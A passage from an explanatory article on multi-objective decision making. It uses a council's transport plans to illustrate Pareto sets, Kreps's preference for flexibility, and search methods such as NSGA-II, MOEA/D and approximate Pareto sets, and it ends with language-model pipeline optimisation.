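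In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied the similar problem of choosing a procedure for analysing data without knowing the true value of some parameter, such as how well a drug works. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure, including a randomised one, does at least as well for every possible value and better for at least one. It is a Bayes procedure if it has the best average performance for some prior, an assignment of probabilities to the possible values. Duanmu (2016) explains in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that with finitely many possible values, every admissible procedure is a Bayes procedure, and every Bayes procedure is admissible if its prior gives each value a positive probability. With infinitely many values, an admissible procedure need not be a Bayes procedure.

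### Utility functions for which C is best

The council might want a plan that is reasonably good on both goals, and might consider two points of clean air necessary for each point of speed. It could then use the smaller of the speed score and half the clean-air score:

u(x) = min(speed, clean air / 2)

This gives 1 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D, so C is best. If the council had already dropped C, it would have to choose B. Adding a very small multiple of the total score would again make the function strictly increasing, and C would still be best.

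The Chebyshev function extends this idea so that any option in the Pareto set can be best. It is named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, and many authors spell it "Tchebycheff". The agent first picks a reference point p that is better than every option on every goal. It then judges each option by its largest weighted shortfall from that point:

u(x) = −maxᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ(x)) − ε Σᵢ wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ(x))

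The second term, in which ε is a tiny positive number, makes the function strictly increasing when all the weights are positive.

To make a particular option best, the agent can set each weight in proportion to 1 divided by that option's shortfall, as Tan, Zhao and Xia (2025) do in *A class of weighted Tchebycheff preference relations and multi-objective optimization*. Suppose the council's reference point is (11, 11). C falls short by 7 on speed and 3 on clean air, and 1/7 and 1/3 are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. With these weights, the plans have the following shortfalls:

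| Plan | Weighted shortfall on speed | Weighted shortfall on clean air | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| D | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

C has the smallest maximum, so it is selected. The same method can select any option in the Pareto set, because the weights are set to make all its weighted shortfalls equal. Another option could then match or beat its maximum only by being at least as good on every goal, which is impossible unless the two have identical scores. If ε is small enough, the second term does not change the result.

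If the agent knows only that its utility function is strictly increasing, it can safely drop only duplicates from the Pareto set. For every remaining option, some Chebyshev function makes that option the only best choice.

### When a mixture can replace an option

An agent that can use mixtures and cares only about average scores may still be able to drop C. A, B and D are enough for every increasing utility function, because the agent can mix them to get whatever else it needs. The lottery between B and D has average scores of 4.4 for speed and 8.4 for clean air. Under the council's rule of taking the smaller of speed and half the clean-air score, its utility is 4.2, compared with 4 for C. The agent should mix only neighbours on the hull. An even mixture of A and D, for example, averages (6, 6), which B dominates.

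Mixing removes the problem of unsupported options because it makes the set of achievable average outcomes convex. Che and colleagues cite the general result that every Pareto-optimal point in a closed convex set maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) applies this to neural networks trained on several tasks. Ordinary training on a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front, but a system that chooses at random between trained networks can reach all of it.

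Whether average scores matter depends on whether the council can alternate between plans. If the plans are timetables, it can run B on 40% of days and D on 60%, and residents will get the average over the year. If the plans are railway lines, the council will build only one. A lottery with the same proportions would give it either B, with a utility of 3, or D, with a utility of 2. The average utility is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, well below C's utility of 4. A lottery's average utility can never exceed that of the best plan in it, so no mixture of the other plans can replace C in a one-off choice.

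The agent can average the scores and then apply its utility function, or apply the function to each possible result and then average the utilities. Both orders give the same answer when the function is a weighted sum, but they can give different answers for other functions. Averaging the scores first isn't always right, even when the agent repeats the decision. Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone who commutes every day. If the employer is flexible, arriving early on some days makes up for arriving late on others, so the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately.

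When results are uncertain, comparing average scores can lead an agent to discard its best option. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe a patient who wants to balance effectiveness and comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. One treatment has an even chance of scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another always scores (0.45, 0.45). The first has better averages, (0.5, 0.5), so the usual filter would remove the second. But the first always gives the patient a utility of 0, while the second gives 0.2025. Röpke and colleagues therefore use a test that compares the full probability distributions of the results, which keeps both treatments.

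People may also reject a mixture however good its averages are. Roijers and colleagues point out that choosing a patient's treatment by tossing a coin may be unethical. Hayes and colleagues describe a dam whose control rule has some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir towards a nearby town. They argue that nobody should consider such a rule, even if its other outcomes are ideal.

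### Deriving the set or assuming it

Many researchers simply take the Pareto set as the answer to a problem with several goals, which Roijers and colleagues call the axiomatic approach. For example, Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* that when nothing is known about preferences, a main aim is to find every point on the Pareto front and at least one option that achieves each point.

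Roijers and colleagues prefer a utility-based approach, in which the agent first collects what it knows about its future utility function and decides whether mixtures are acceptable, then looks for a coverage set that fits. They conclude that an agent needs the whole Pareto set, apart from duplicates, only if its utility function might not be a weighted sum, it doesn't yet know which function it will have, and it can't use mixtures.

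Even a little knowledge of the council's preferences can shrink the set. If the council knows that it will use a weighted sum and that clean air will count at least as much as speed, then w is at most 0.5 and it needs only B and D. Or it might know that, for a given total score, it prefers the two scores to be closer together. Plans A, C and D each total 12, so the council would prefer (6, 6) to any of them. B scores (8, 6), which is better still, so the council needs only B. Roijers and colleagues warn that this second assumption is strong, and it makes sense only if a point of speed and a point of clean air are comparable.

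Hayes and colleagues object to the axiomatic approach mainly because the Pareto set is often too large to compute, and an agent that ignores what it knows may spend much of its effort on options it would never choose. The utility-based approach, however, is only as reliable as its assumptions. Keeping C adds one row to the council's table, while wrongly dropping it could deprive the council of its best plan. In a large problem, assuming a weighted sum saves much more work, but it may also remove most of the Pareto set. A mining company that sells at market prices has a good reason to make that assumption, but a council that uses weighted sums only because they are easy to compute does not.

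## What a set is worth when future priorities are unknown

Keeping several plans open usually costs money. The council has to pay for surveys of three routes instead of one, and landowners may want a fee for holding their land. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the council can expect to do by choosing later, when it knows how much speed matters, than by picking the most promising plan today.

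### Choosing among menus

Economists treat this as a two-stage choice. The agent first chooses a menu, or set of options, and later picks one option from it. A menu is worth as much as its best item if the agent already knows what it will want, but it can be worth more than any single item on it if the agent doesn't know.

Koopmans, who defined efficient production in 1951, tried a decade later to formalise the behaviour of agents that want to keep their future preferences open (*On Flexibility of Future Preference*, 1962). In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he gave the example of a planner who builds equipment that can make many different products, even though more specialised equipment would be cheaper if the future product mix were known. He thought the idea was important in practice but hard to formalise, and admitted that his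 own attempt "did not carry very far".

Kreps (1979) developed the formal theory in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. His example is a diner choosing a menu before knowing which meal they will want. A menu with only steak is worth 0.9, one with only chicken is worth 0.1, and one with both is worth 1. These values fit someone who has a 90% chance of wanting steak and a 10% chance of wanting chicken, and gets 1 from the right meal and 0 from the wrong one.

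Kreps does not assume that the agent thinks in terms of future tastes. He starts from the agent's ranking of menus and imposes two axioms on it, which hold for all menus X, Y and Z:

1. If X contains everything in Y, then X is at least as good as Y.
2. If adding Y to X makes X no better, then adding Y to the larger menu X ∪ Z makes that no better either.

*Closure operators* (2022) calls the first axiom "desire for flexibility" and the second "ordinal submodularity". An agent with uncertain tastes will satisfy both. If chicken adds nothing to a menu, then whatever the agent turns out to want, the menu already has something at least as good as chicken. This is still true after fish is added, so chicken adds nothing to the larger menu either.

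Kreps proved the converse, which is much less obvious. When the list of options is finite, any ranking of menus that satisfies the two axioms has a set S of possible future tastes behind it, with a utility U(x, s) for each option x under each taste s, such that the agent ranks menus by

V(X) = Σₛ max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x in X

For each taste, the agent takes the best item on the menu, and it then adds up the utilities of those items. These utilities are already weighted by the probability of each taste.

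The tastes can be built from the ranking. Each menu defines a taste that is satisfied by exactly those items that would improve the menu. For the diner, chicken improves the steak menu and steak improves the chicken menu, so one taste is for chicken and the other is for steak. With a weight of 0.1 on the taste for chicken and 0.9 on the taste for steak, the formula returns the diner's three values.

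### Why a coverage set loses nothing

Adding an option y to a menu X raises its value by

V(X ∪ {y}) − V(X) = Σₛ max(0, U(y, s) − best utility in X under s)

An option adds value to a set only if some utility function the agent might have ranks it strictly above everything already in the set. A coverage set contains a best option for every such utility function, so no option outside it can add value. A coverage set is therefore worth exactly as much as the full set of feasible options.

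This result depends on knowing which preferences are possible. Plan C adds nothing to A, B and D if the council is certain to use a weighted sum, but it adds value if the council might instead rank plans by the smaller of speed and half the clean-air score, because C is best under that rule.

The agent also has to know its priorities when it chooses. Suppose the council will learn either that only speed matters or that only clean air does, and both are equally likely. A set with just plans A and D contains the best plan for each case. But if the council has to choose before it finds out, A and D each have an average utility of 6, while B has 7. So a set can contain the best plan for each case and still lack the best compromise for an agent that doesn't yet know its priorities. This can't happen if the set contains a best plan for every possible weighting of the goals, because an agent that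 is unsure of its weights maximises a weighted sum with the average weights, and the set contains a best plan for those too.

### The value of the council's choice

Suppose the council will use a weighted sum, and the weight w on speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the council commits to one plan now, the average weight is 0.5, so B is worth 7.00 and every other plan is worth 6.00. If it waits until it knows w, it will choose as follows:

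| Weight on speed | Plan chosen | Contribution to average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | D | ∫(10 − 8w) dw = 3.36 |
| 0.4 to 2/3 | B | ∫(6 + 2w) dw = 1.88 |
| 2/3 to 1 | A | ∫(2 + 8w) dw = 2.89 |

The total is 8.13, so the set is worth 1.13 more than its best member. Adding C and E leaves the total at 8.13.

This difference is the largest loss of utility the council should accept to keep the choice open. Because the weights add up to 1, a delay that lowers every plan's score by one point on both goals lowers utility by one point, whatever the weights are. The council should accept that delay, since 7.13 is still more than 7.00. If the delay lowered the scores by two points on both goals, the council should take B now.

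All of the extra value comes from learning. If the council knew no more next year than it does today, it would still choose B, and the set would be worth only 7.00. Learning which goal matters more, even without the exact weights, would provide almost nine-tenths of the extra value, because the council would then choose A or D and get an average utility of 8.00.

The gain also depends on how far apart the possible weights are. If the council is sure w will fall between 0.4 and 2/3, B is best in every case and there is no reason to pay for the others. If w will be either 0 or 1 with equal probability, A and D together are worth 10, three points more than B alone.

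### Inferring beliefs from choices

Kreps's theorem guarantees that some set of future tastes fits the agent's ranking of menus, but many sets may fit it equally well. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of an agent who chooses among menus made up of three items and always prefers the longer menu. One explanation is that the agent has three possible tastes, each with a different favourite item valued at 2 and the other two items valued at 1. Another is that each taste values the three items at 2, 1 and 0, with a different item in each position under each taste. Menus of one, two and three items are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation and 3, 5 and 6 under the second, so both produce the same ranking. Yet the agent is always indifferent between two items in the first explanation and never in the second.

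Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, object that an agent that likes long menus, whatever is on them, also satisfies Kreps's axioms, and that nothing in the theory connects the menu to what the agent eventually picks. They start instead from a partial ranking, much like dominance, which the agent's later preferences may complete in different ways. They also require that the agent never later choose something it was willing to give up in advance. In their model, a preference for flexibility follows from these assumptions. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* reaches a similar result for an agent that leaves its options open whenever it is in doubt. Under standard assumptions, any indecision produces a preference for flexibility.

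Dekel and colleagues narrow down the possible tastes by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, if the items are labelled 1, 2 and 3, a menu might offer item 1 or an even lottery between items 2 and 3. Suppose an even lottery between items 1 and 2 is then added. Under the first explanation, the menu's value stays at 5, because the new lottery is never better than what was already available. Under the second, the value rises from 4.5 to 5, because one taste ranks the new lottery first. Whether the agent cares about the addition therefore shows which of the two explanations fits. Dekel and colleagues prove that, in general, essentially only one set of tastes fits, provided each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility.

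Even then, the probabilities remain unknown, because choices among menus reveal only the product of how likely a taste is and how much the diner gains from satisfying it. The diner might have a 90% chance of wanting steak and a 10% chance of wanting chicken, with a gain of 1 from getting either. Or the chances might be 50% each, with a gain of 1.8 from steak and 0.2 from chicken. In both cases, the steak menu is worth 0.9, the chicken menu 0.1 and the menu with both 1.

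Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, separate the probability of a taste from its stakes by also observing what the agent later picks. If the diner orders steak on 90% of visits, the probability is 0.9, and the stakes can then be worked out. This works only if the diner predicts their own behaviour correctly, which requires two conditions. Any item that makes a menu strictly better must sometimes be chosen, and any item that is sometimes chosen, other than to break a tie, must make the menu strictly better. If only the first condition holds, the agent has overlooked some of its future tastes. For example, a diner might see no point in having fish on the menu and then order it one evening in five. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that their test needs a great many observations, and that an agent surprised by a taste will probably expect it the next time.

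*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) shows how to recover beliefs without observing later choices. In its example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier before knowing whether demand will be high or low. Only the retailer will see demand, but both will see an index of consumer confidence, so the contract can offer one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. The retailer's willingness to trade a better menu in one case for a better menu in the other reveals how much more likely high demand is when confidence is high than when it is low. The stakes cancel out because both sides of the comparison involve the same taste.

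Suppose these trades show that high demand is twice as likely under high confidence as under low, and that low demand is a third as likely. Since the probabilities of high and low demand must add up to 1 in each case, high demand has a probability of 0.8 under high confidence and 0.4 under low. The method requires the index's own probabilities to be known and the index to be informative enough about demand. If demand had nothing to do with confidence, its probabilities could not be worked out from the trades.

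The council faces a version of this problem when it calculates the value of its own set. The weights add up to 1 only by convention, but this convention determines how much is at stake under each set of priorities. Suppose w will be either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. If the weights add up to 1, the best single plan is B, with an average score of 7.0. The council could instead fix the weight of speed at 1, so that the weight of clean air is either 0.25 or 4. Once it knew its priorities, it would make the same choices as before. But the scores are now much larger in the case where clean air matters more, so the best single plan becomes D, with an average of 23.25 against 20.75 for B.

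A mining company avoids this difficulty because it measures everything in money. An agent without a common unit can still identify the options in its coverage set, since that depends only on which option is best under each possible choice of priorities. But before it can assign the set a meaningful value, it must decide how to compare gains under different priorities.

### Expecting the worst

Some agents can't assign probabilities to their future tastes at all. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, describe a cautious agent that values a menu by its best item under the worst taste:

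V(X) = minₛ max U(x, s)

If the council knows nothing about what w will be and wants a guarantee, B alone ensures a utility of at least 6, which is what B gives when only clean air matters. Having A, B and D available raises this minimum to 6.8, reached only at w = 0.4, so the set is worth 0.8 more than its best member. A coverage set is still worth as much as the whole list, because it does equally well at every w. A council that wants only this guarantee could also drop A, since B and D alone ensure 6.8.

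The cautious rule satisfies Kreps's first axiom but can violate the second. Suppose a diner might want steak, chicken or fish, and gets 1 from the right meal and 0 from the others. For a cautious diner, adding chicken to a menu with only steak leaves its value at 0, because the diner might still want fish. But adding chicken to a menu of steak and fish raises its value from 0 to 1, because the menu then includes every meal the diner might want.

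Gorno and Natenzon prove that the cautious formula can represent every ranking of menus in which a larger menu is never worse, so a good fit is not evidence of pessimism. For example, the formula fits even Kreps's original diner if steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 1 under one taste, and steak is worth 1 and chicken 0.1 under another. Taking the best dish on the menu under each taste, and then the lower of the two values, gives 0.9 for steak alone, 0.1 for chicken alone and 1 for both.

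### When fewer options are better

Both formulas assume that an extra option never harms the agent. Dekel and colleagues mention three reasons why it might: the agent may gain a strategic advantage by committing itself, be tempted by something it would rather not choose, or find a long menu hard to analyse.

Temptation has received the most attention. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) survey models in which people want to remove tempting options from their future choices. In some of these models, a temptation does harm even if the person resists it, because resisting takes effort.

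Suppose the council expects an election just before the decision, and there is a probability q that it will then judge plans by speed alone, whatever its real priorities. If that happens, it will choose A, which is worth only 6 on average by its real priorities. The value of keeping A, B and D falls to

(1 − q) × 8.13 + q × 6

This is below the 7.00 from committing to B if q is more than about 53%. The council could instead keep some freedom by passing a rule that any plan must score at least 6 for clean air, which removes A and keeps B and D. A council swayed by the election would then choose B, and the set would be worth 7.80 − 0.80q. This is better than committing to B unless the council is certain to be swayed, and better than keeping all three plans if q is above 25%.

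Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, find a similar rule for people deciding how much to save. These people value having more choices because they expect to learn more about their needs, but they also expect to be tempted to overspend. The best restriction always includes a minimum level of savings. Without temptation, it is best to leave every choice open.

Other people can also exploit an agent's flexibility. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) models a consumer who buys two kinds of goods and doesn't yet know which will matter more. If the consumer can move money between them, a seller with market power can charge a higher price. Fixed budgets prevent this, but they also stop the consumer from spending more on whichever kind turns out to matter more. They are worth more when the seller's markup is larger, and less when there is more to gain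 from moving the money.

The consumer may also have to spend attention working out which goods matter, and an uncommitted consumer who doesn't can only guess. Likewise, if a public consultation to settle the council's priorities would lose it more than 1.13 points, the council should choose B without consulting.

An official who expects to be judged in hindsight has another reason to prefer a short menu. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), the agent chooses with incomplete information and is then compared with someone who knew everything and chose from the same menu. An extra option can raise that standard without helping the agent meet it. Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper argue in *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* that an agent who will never resolve its own doubts may also want fewer undominated options.

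### The cost of waiting

Even an agent with perfect self-control can lose by waiting. If a year's delay reduces the benefits of every plan by a fixed percentage, the council breaks even at a loss of about 14%, which reduces the 8.13 from waiting to the 7.00 from building B now. If it expects to lose more than that, it should build B now, however unsure it is of its priorities.

Options may also disappear while the agent waits. If any one of the council's plans A, B and D falls through, the other two are still worth at least 7.33 on average, which is more than B alone. If two fall through, the last one is worth 7.00 at most, and the council will have accepted a delay and gained nothing from it. The council should therefore worry most about events that could remove several plans at once, such as a cut to the whole transport budget.

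*Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* (Barberà and Grodal, 2026) studies an agent that knows its tastes perfectly but not which options will still be available when it chooses. This agent may value a second-best option as a backup, and so prefer a larger menu even when the smaller one contains the same best option.

For such an agent, a coverage set can be worth less than the full list. Plan C adds nothing while D is available, but if D becomes unavailable, C is the best plan whenever w is below 1/3, and having it raises the council's average utility from 7.33 to 7.67. If there is a 30% chance of losing D and no chance of losing the other plans, keeping C raises expected utility by 0.10. Keeping C on file is therefore worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 0.10 of utility.

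## Searching for the set

The council could write its five plans in a table. If it instead had to decide yes or no on each of 30 road junctions, it would have more than a billion plans, too many to score and filter one by one. An engineer who can set bus frequencies to any value has infinitely many options. In such cases a computer has to search for the Pareto set, or a good sample of it, while scoring only a small fraction of the options.

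### Sweeping the weights

The simplest method runs ordinary single-goal software many times, once for each of a list of evenly spaced weights. Each run finds the option with the highest weighted sum, and the method collects the different answers. For the council's plans, six weights on speed from 0 to 1 yield D for the first two, a tie between B and D for the third, B for the fourth, and A for the last two. No choice of weights yields C, because C is unsupported.

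This failure doesn't occur in convex problems, where the front has no dents. Das and Dennis (1997) give a geometrical argument for why in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. Williams and Cai (2024) warn in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* that the method may work poorly on other problems, such as planning a delivery round.

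Even in a convex problem, evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced options, an observation that Leyffer (2005), in *A Note on Multiobjective Optimization and Complementarity Constraints*, credits to Das and Dennis. Suppose the council can give a bus network any speed s from 0 to 10, and the best clean-air score it can then achieve is 10 − s²/10. With weight w on speed, the weighted sum is highest at s = 5w/(1 − w), or at 10 if the formula gives more than that:

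| Weight on speed | Speed | Clean air |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 9.84 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 8.89 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.38 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

The sweep finds the fastest network twice and no network with a speed between 3.33 and 7.5. A weighted sum picks the point where the slope of the front matches the exchange rate, so equal steps in the weights can give points that are unevenly spaced along the front. Where the front is nearly straight, a small change in the weights moves the answer a long way. At a corner or an end, many weights give the same answer.

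The spacing also depends on the units. If the planners scored clean air out of 100 instead of 10, the same six weights would give speeds of 0, 0.13, 0.33, 0.75, 2 and 10, so five of the six networks would be very slow.

Leyffer's remedy is to let the computer choose weights that put the two closest options in the sample as far apart as possible. The method replaces each single-goal problem with equations that hold at its best point. In a problem that isn't convex, those equations can also hold at a bad point, and Leyffer gives an example where the computer could return an option that is locally the worst on both goals.

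### Optimising one goal under limits on the others

The epsilon-constraint method avoids weights. The computer maximises one goal while requiring a minimum score on each of the others, then changes the minimums and repeats. For the council, it can maximise speed and each time demand one more point of clean air than the last answer had:

| Minimum clean air | Plans that qualify | Fastest of them |
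|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| 3 | B, C, D, E | B |
| 7 | C, D | C |
| 9 | D | D |
| 11 | none | search ends |

With a minimum of 7, the method returns C, because B falls below the minimum and C is faster than D. It never returns E, because B is faster and meets every minimum that E meets.

The same approach can reach any option x in the Pareto set, even where the front curves inward. It does so by setting the minimum on every goal but one equal to x's score. No option that meets these minimums can beat x on the remaining goal, because it would then dominate x.

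Ties can still cause trouble. If the list included plan F, which is as fast as A but has dirtier air, the first run might return F. The computer can rule out F by running again with speed fixed at 10 and maximising clean air.

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of goals. Trying ten limits on one other goal takes ten runs, but trying every combination of ten limits on each of five other goals takes 100,000. Leyffer notes that some combinations of limits are impossible to meet, so many of those runs may be wasted.

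Adding a limit can also turn an easy problem into a hard one. A computer can quickly find the shortest route across a large road network, but finding the shortest route whose tolls stay within a budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, trace this to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A weight sweep avoids this difficulty because it combines each road's length and toll into a weighted sum, which a shortest-route method can treat as a length.

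### Normal-boundary intersection

Das and Dennis proposed normal-boundary intersection in 1998 to get evenly spaced options. The computer first finds the best option for each goal, which in the bus example gives the score vectors (0, 10) and (10, 0). It draws a straight line between them and marks evenly spaced points on it. From each point, it moves outwards at right angles to the line until it reaches the farthest achievable score vector.

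With six starting points, this gives bus networks with speeds of 0, 3.1, 5.2, 7.0, 8.6 and 10. Neighbouring score vectors are 2.8 to 3.2 points apart, compared with 0 to 6.1 for the weight sweep. Scoring clean air out of 100 would not change the six networks, as long as the computer also rescales its direction of travel.

For a starting point p and a direction n, the computer looks for the option x and distance t that solve

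maximise t, subject to v(x) = p + t·n

Shukla (2007), in *On the Normal Boundary Intersection Method for Generation of Efficient Front*, points out that this finds the edge of what is achievable, and where the edge has a dent, some options on it may be dominated. de Weck and Willcox, in lecture notes for a course at MIT, recommend running a dominance filter on the results. Shukla instead changes the equation to an inequality:

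maximise t, subject to vᵢ(x) ≥ pᵢ + t·nᵢ for every goal i

The option now only has to be at least as good as a point on the line, rather than lie on it. This matters even more for separate options such as the council's plans, because a line can miss all of them. For example, there are five evenly spaced starting points between D and A: (2, 10), (4, 8), (6, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 2). With the original equation, the computer finds nothing from (6, 6) or (8, 4). With Shukla's inequality, it finds D, C, B, B and A respectively. From (4, 8), C matches the starting point exactly, while B falls two points short on clean air and D falls two points short on speed.

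When an answer lies off the line, Shukla also uses it to work out which other starting points would lead to dominated parts of the edge, so the computer can skip them. But the inequality guarantees only that no option beats the answer on every goal. A plan like F could still be included because of a tie, so a final filter remains useful.

### Evolutionary search

The methods above need software that reliably solves single-goal problems. There may be none if the scores come from a complicated simulation, or if the search can get stuck at options that are better than their neighbours but far from the best overall. Evolutionary methods instead keep a population of options and improve it by trial and error. One of the best-known is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. Each generation has four steps:

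1. The program combines pairs of existing options and makes random changes, until it has as many new options as old ones.
2. It pools the old and new options, so that new ones replace old ones only if they compare well.
3. It sorts the pool into layers. The undominated options form layer 1. The program sets them aside, and the options that are now undominated form layer 2, and so on.
4. It fills the next population one layer at a time. When a layer doesn't fit, it takes the options in the least crowded parts of that layer.

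To measure crowding, the program sorts the layer by each goal in turn. It divides the gap between the scores of an option's two neighbours by the range of scores on that goal, then adds up the results across all goals to get the option's crowding distance. Options at either end of the range on any goal get an infinite distance, so the program ranks them ahead of all others in the layer.

Suppose the program can keep only three of the council's five plans. Layer 1 contains A, B, C and D, so it must drop one. It keeps A and D because they are at the ends. B's neighbours are A and C, which gives it a crowding distance of 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. C's neighbours are B and D, which gives it 6/8 + 4/8 = 1.25. The program therefore drops C, even though no other plan dominates it. Anyone who wants the whole Pareto set should use a large population or record every undominated option separately.

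In most of Deb and colleagues' tests, NSGA-II spread its options more widely and came closer to the true front than two other evolutionary methods, but it can't guarantee either result. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015) note in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* that only an exhaustive search gives a guarantee for non-convex problems.

Ranking by dominance works badly with more than about three goals. Few options dominate one another when there are many goals, so nearly the whole population lands in layer 1, and the program can no longer use the layers to choose which options to build on.

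*MOEA/D* (Zhang and Li, 2007) splits the problem into many single-goal subproblems, each with its own weights, and solves them together. The population contains the best option found so far for each subproblem. To find a better option for one subproblem, the program combines options from subproblems with similar weights, because their best options are probably similar too. The new option replaces the current one in any of these neighbouring subproblems where it is better. If each subproblem uses a Chebyshev function, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall, the program can find unsupported options such as C.

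Choosing the weights is again a problem, because the best spacing depends on the shape of the front, which the user doesn't know in advance. Giagkiozis and Fleming also question whether splitting the problem gives any built-in advantage when there are many goals. They calculated that a random new option had almost the same chance of counting as an improvement under a Chebyshev function as under dominance, as long as the search improved all the goals in balance. They hypothesise that dominance-based programs do worse because they fail to keep this balance.

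### Why the exact set can be enormous

Sometimes even a perfect search would return too many plans. Suppose the first of the council's 30 junctions is worth 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. At each junction, the council must give all the points either to speed or to clean air. Every plan has the same total score, so any gain in speed means an equal loss in clean air, and no two plans have the same speed score. None of the billion or so plans dominates another, so all of them belong to the Pareto set.

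Papadimitriou and Yannakakis report that exact Pareto-optimal sets typically grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and *Efficiently computing succinct trade-off curves* adds that they are infinite for continuous problems. But a council that was certain to use a weighted sum would need only two of the billion plans, the one that gives every point to speed and the one that gives them all to clean air.

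An agent without that knowledge can settle for a set that is almost as good on every goal. When all scores are positive, a set S is within a factor of 1 + e of the full set if

for every option x, some s in S has (1 + e)·vᵢ(s) ≥ vᵢ(x) for every goal i

With e = 0.1, no option beats its stand-in by more than 10% on any goal. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that, for a fixed number of goals, there is always a set of such stand-ins whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/e.

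The proof uses a grid. Suppose speed and clean air both range from 1 to 1,000. Divide the speed scores into strips whose upper end is 1.1 times their lower end, so that they run from 1 to 1.1, from 1.1 to 1.21 and so on. The number of strips needed to reach 1,000 is

ln(1,000) / ln(1.1) = 72.5, rounded up to 73

The search keeps only the option with the cleanest air from each strip that contains any options. Every other option in that strip is at most 10% faster, and its air is no cleaner. So 73 options are enough, however many there were at the start.

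A wider range of scores adds relatively few strips. If scores run from 1 to a million, 145 strips are enough. For the 30 junctions, about 220 plans can represent more than a billion. Greater precision requires more strips. With e = 0.01 and scores up to 1,000, the council would need 695.

Each extra goal multiplies the number of boxes in the grid by 73. The computer divides every goal but one into strips and keeps the best option on the last goal from each box:

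| Goals | Options that are always enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73 |
| 3 | 5,329 |
| 4 | 389,017 |
| 5 | about 28 million |
| 6 | about 2.1 billion |

These are upper limits, and many boxes may be empty in practice. But with six goals, the theorem alone does not guarantee that the set will be small enough to use.

For some utility functions, solutions with close scores on every goal are also close in utility. If no score of x is more than 10% above the matching score of s, then no weighted sum of x is more than 10% above that of s either. The agent therefore loses at most about 9% of the best available utility, whatever its weights are. The same holds for a council that judges plans by their weaker score, but not for one with a strict minimum. If the law requires a clean-air score of 6, a stand-in that scores 5.5 can't replace a plan that scores 6.

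### Finding the smaller set

A small set may exist but still be hard to find. Picking the cleanest plan in each strip means optimising one goal under limits on another, which can be NP-hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis replace this with an easier task. Given a target for each goal, the computer must either produce an option that meets every target or report that no option exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + e. If some option meets the targets but none exceeds them by that much, either answer is acceptable.

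They prove that a computer can build the smaller set efficiently exactly when it can do this task efficiently. The computer sets targets at each corner of the grid and keeps the undominated options it finds. The grid and the tolerance in the task both introduce error, and the two errors multiply, so the strips must grow by a factor of √1.1, or about 1.049, to keep the result within 10%. With two goals and scores up to 1,000, this takes about 21,000 sets of targets.

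The tolerance can make a large difference. Suppose a network operator wants many separate routes between two points but also wants the longest one to be short. With a strict limit on length, no efficient method can get within any constant factor of the largest possible number of routes unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems of this kind have fast solutions. Yet an efficient method can build a set that is within a factor of 2 on both goals. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis also show that getting arbitrarily close is NP-hard here. For shortest routes with two goals, such as length and tolls, an efficient method can get as close as the user likes.

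### A search over language-model pipelines

Database designers faced trade-offs of this kind before language models existed. In *Multiobjective Query Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis describe Mariposa, a database system whose users state how much they would pay to get an answer within a given time. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2026) present MOAR, a newer system that deals with accuracy and cost. It returns a set of options without asking users how much they would pay for more accuracy.

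MOAR's options are pipelines, sequences of steps in which a language model or ordinary code processes documents. For example, public defenders in a Californian city want to search tens of thousands of pages of police reports and court transcripts for factors that lengthen sentences, such as threats with a firearm, and check whether courts apply them equally across racial groups. They could give each document to an expensive model, split it into sections first, or use code to pick out the relevant passages for a cheaper model.

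There are infinitely many such pipelines, because one can always rewrite a pipeline again. The steps also interact, so a computer can't choose the best version of each step separately. A step that extracts very short passages may be more accurate on its own but leave the next step without the context it needs. MOAR therefore scores only complete pipelines and arranges them in a tree that starts from the user's original.

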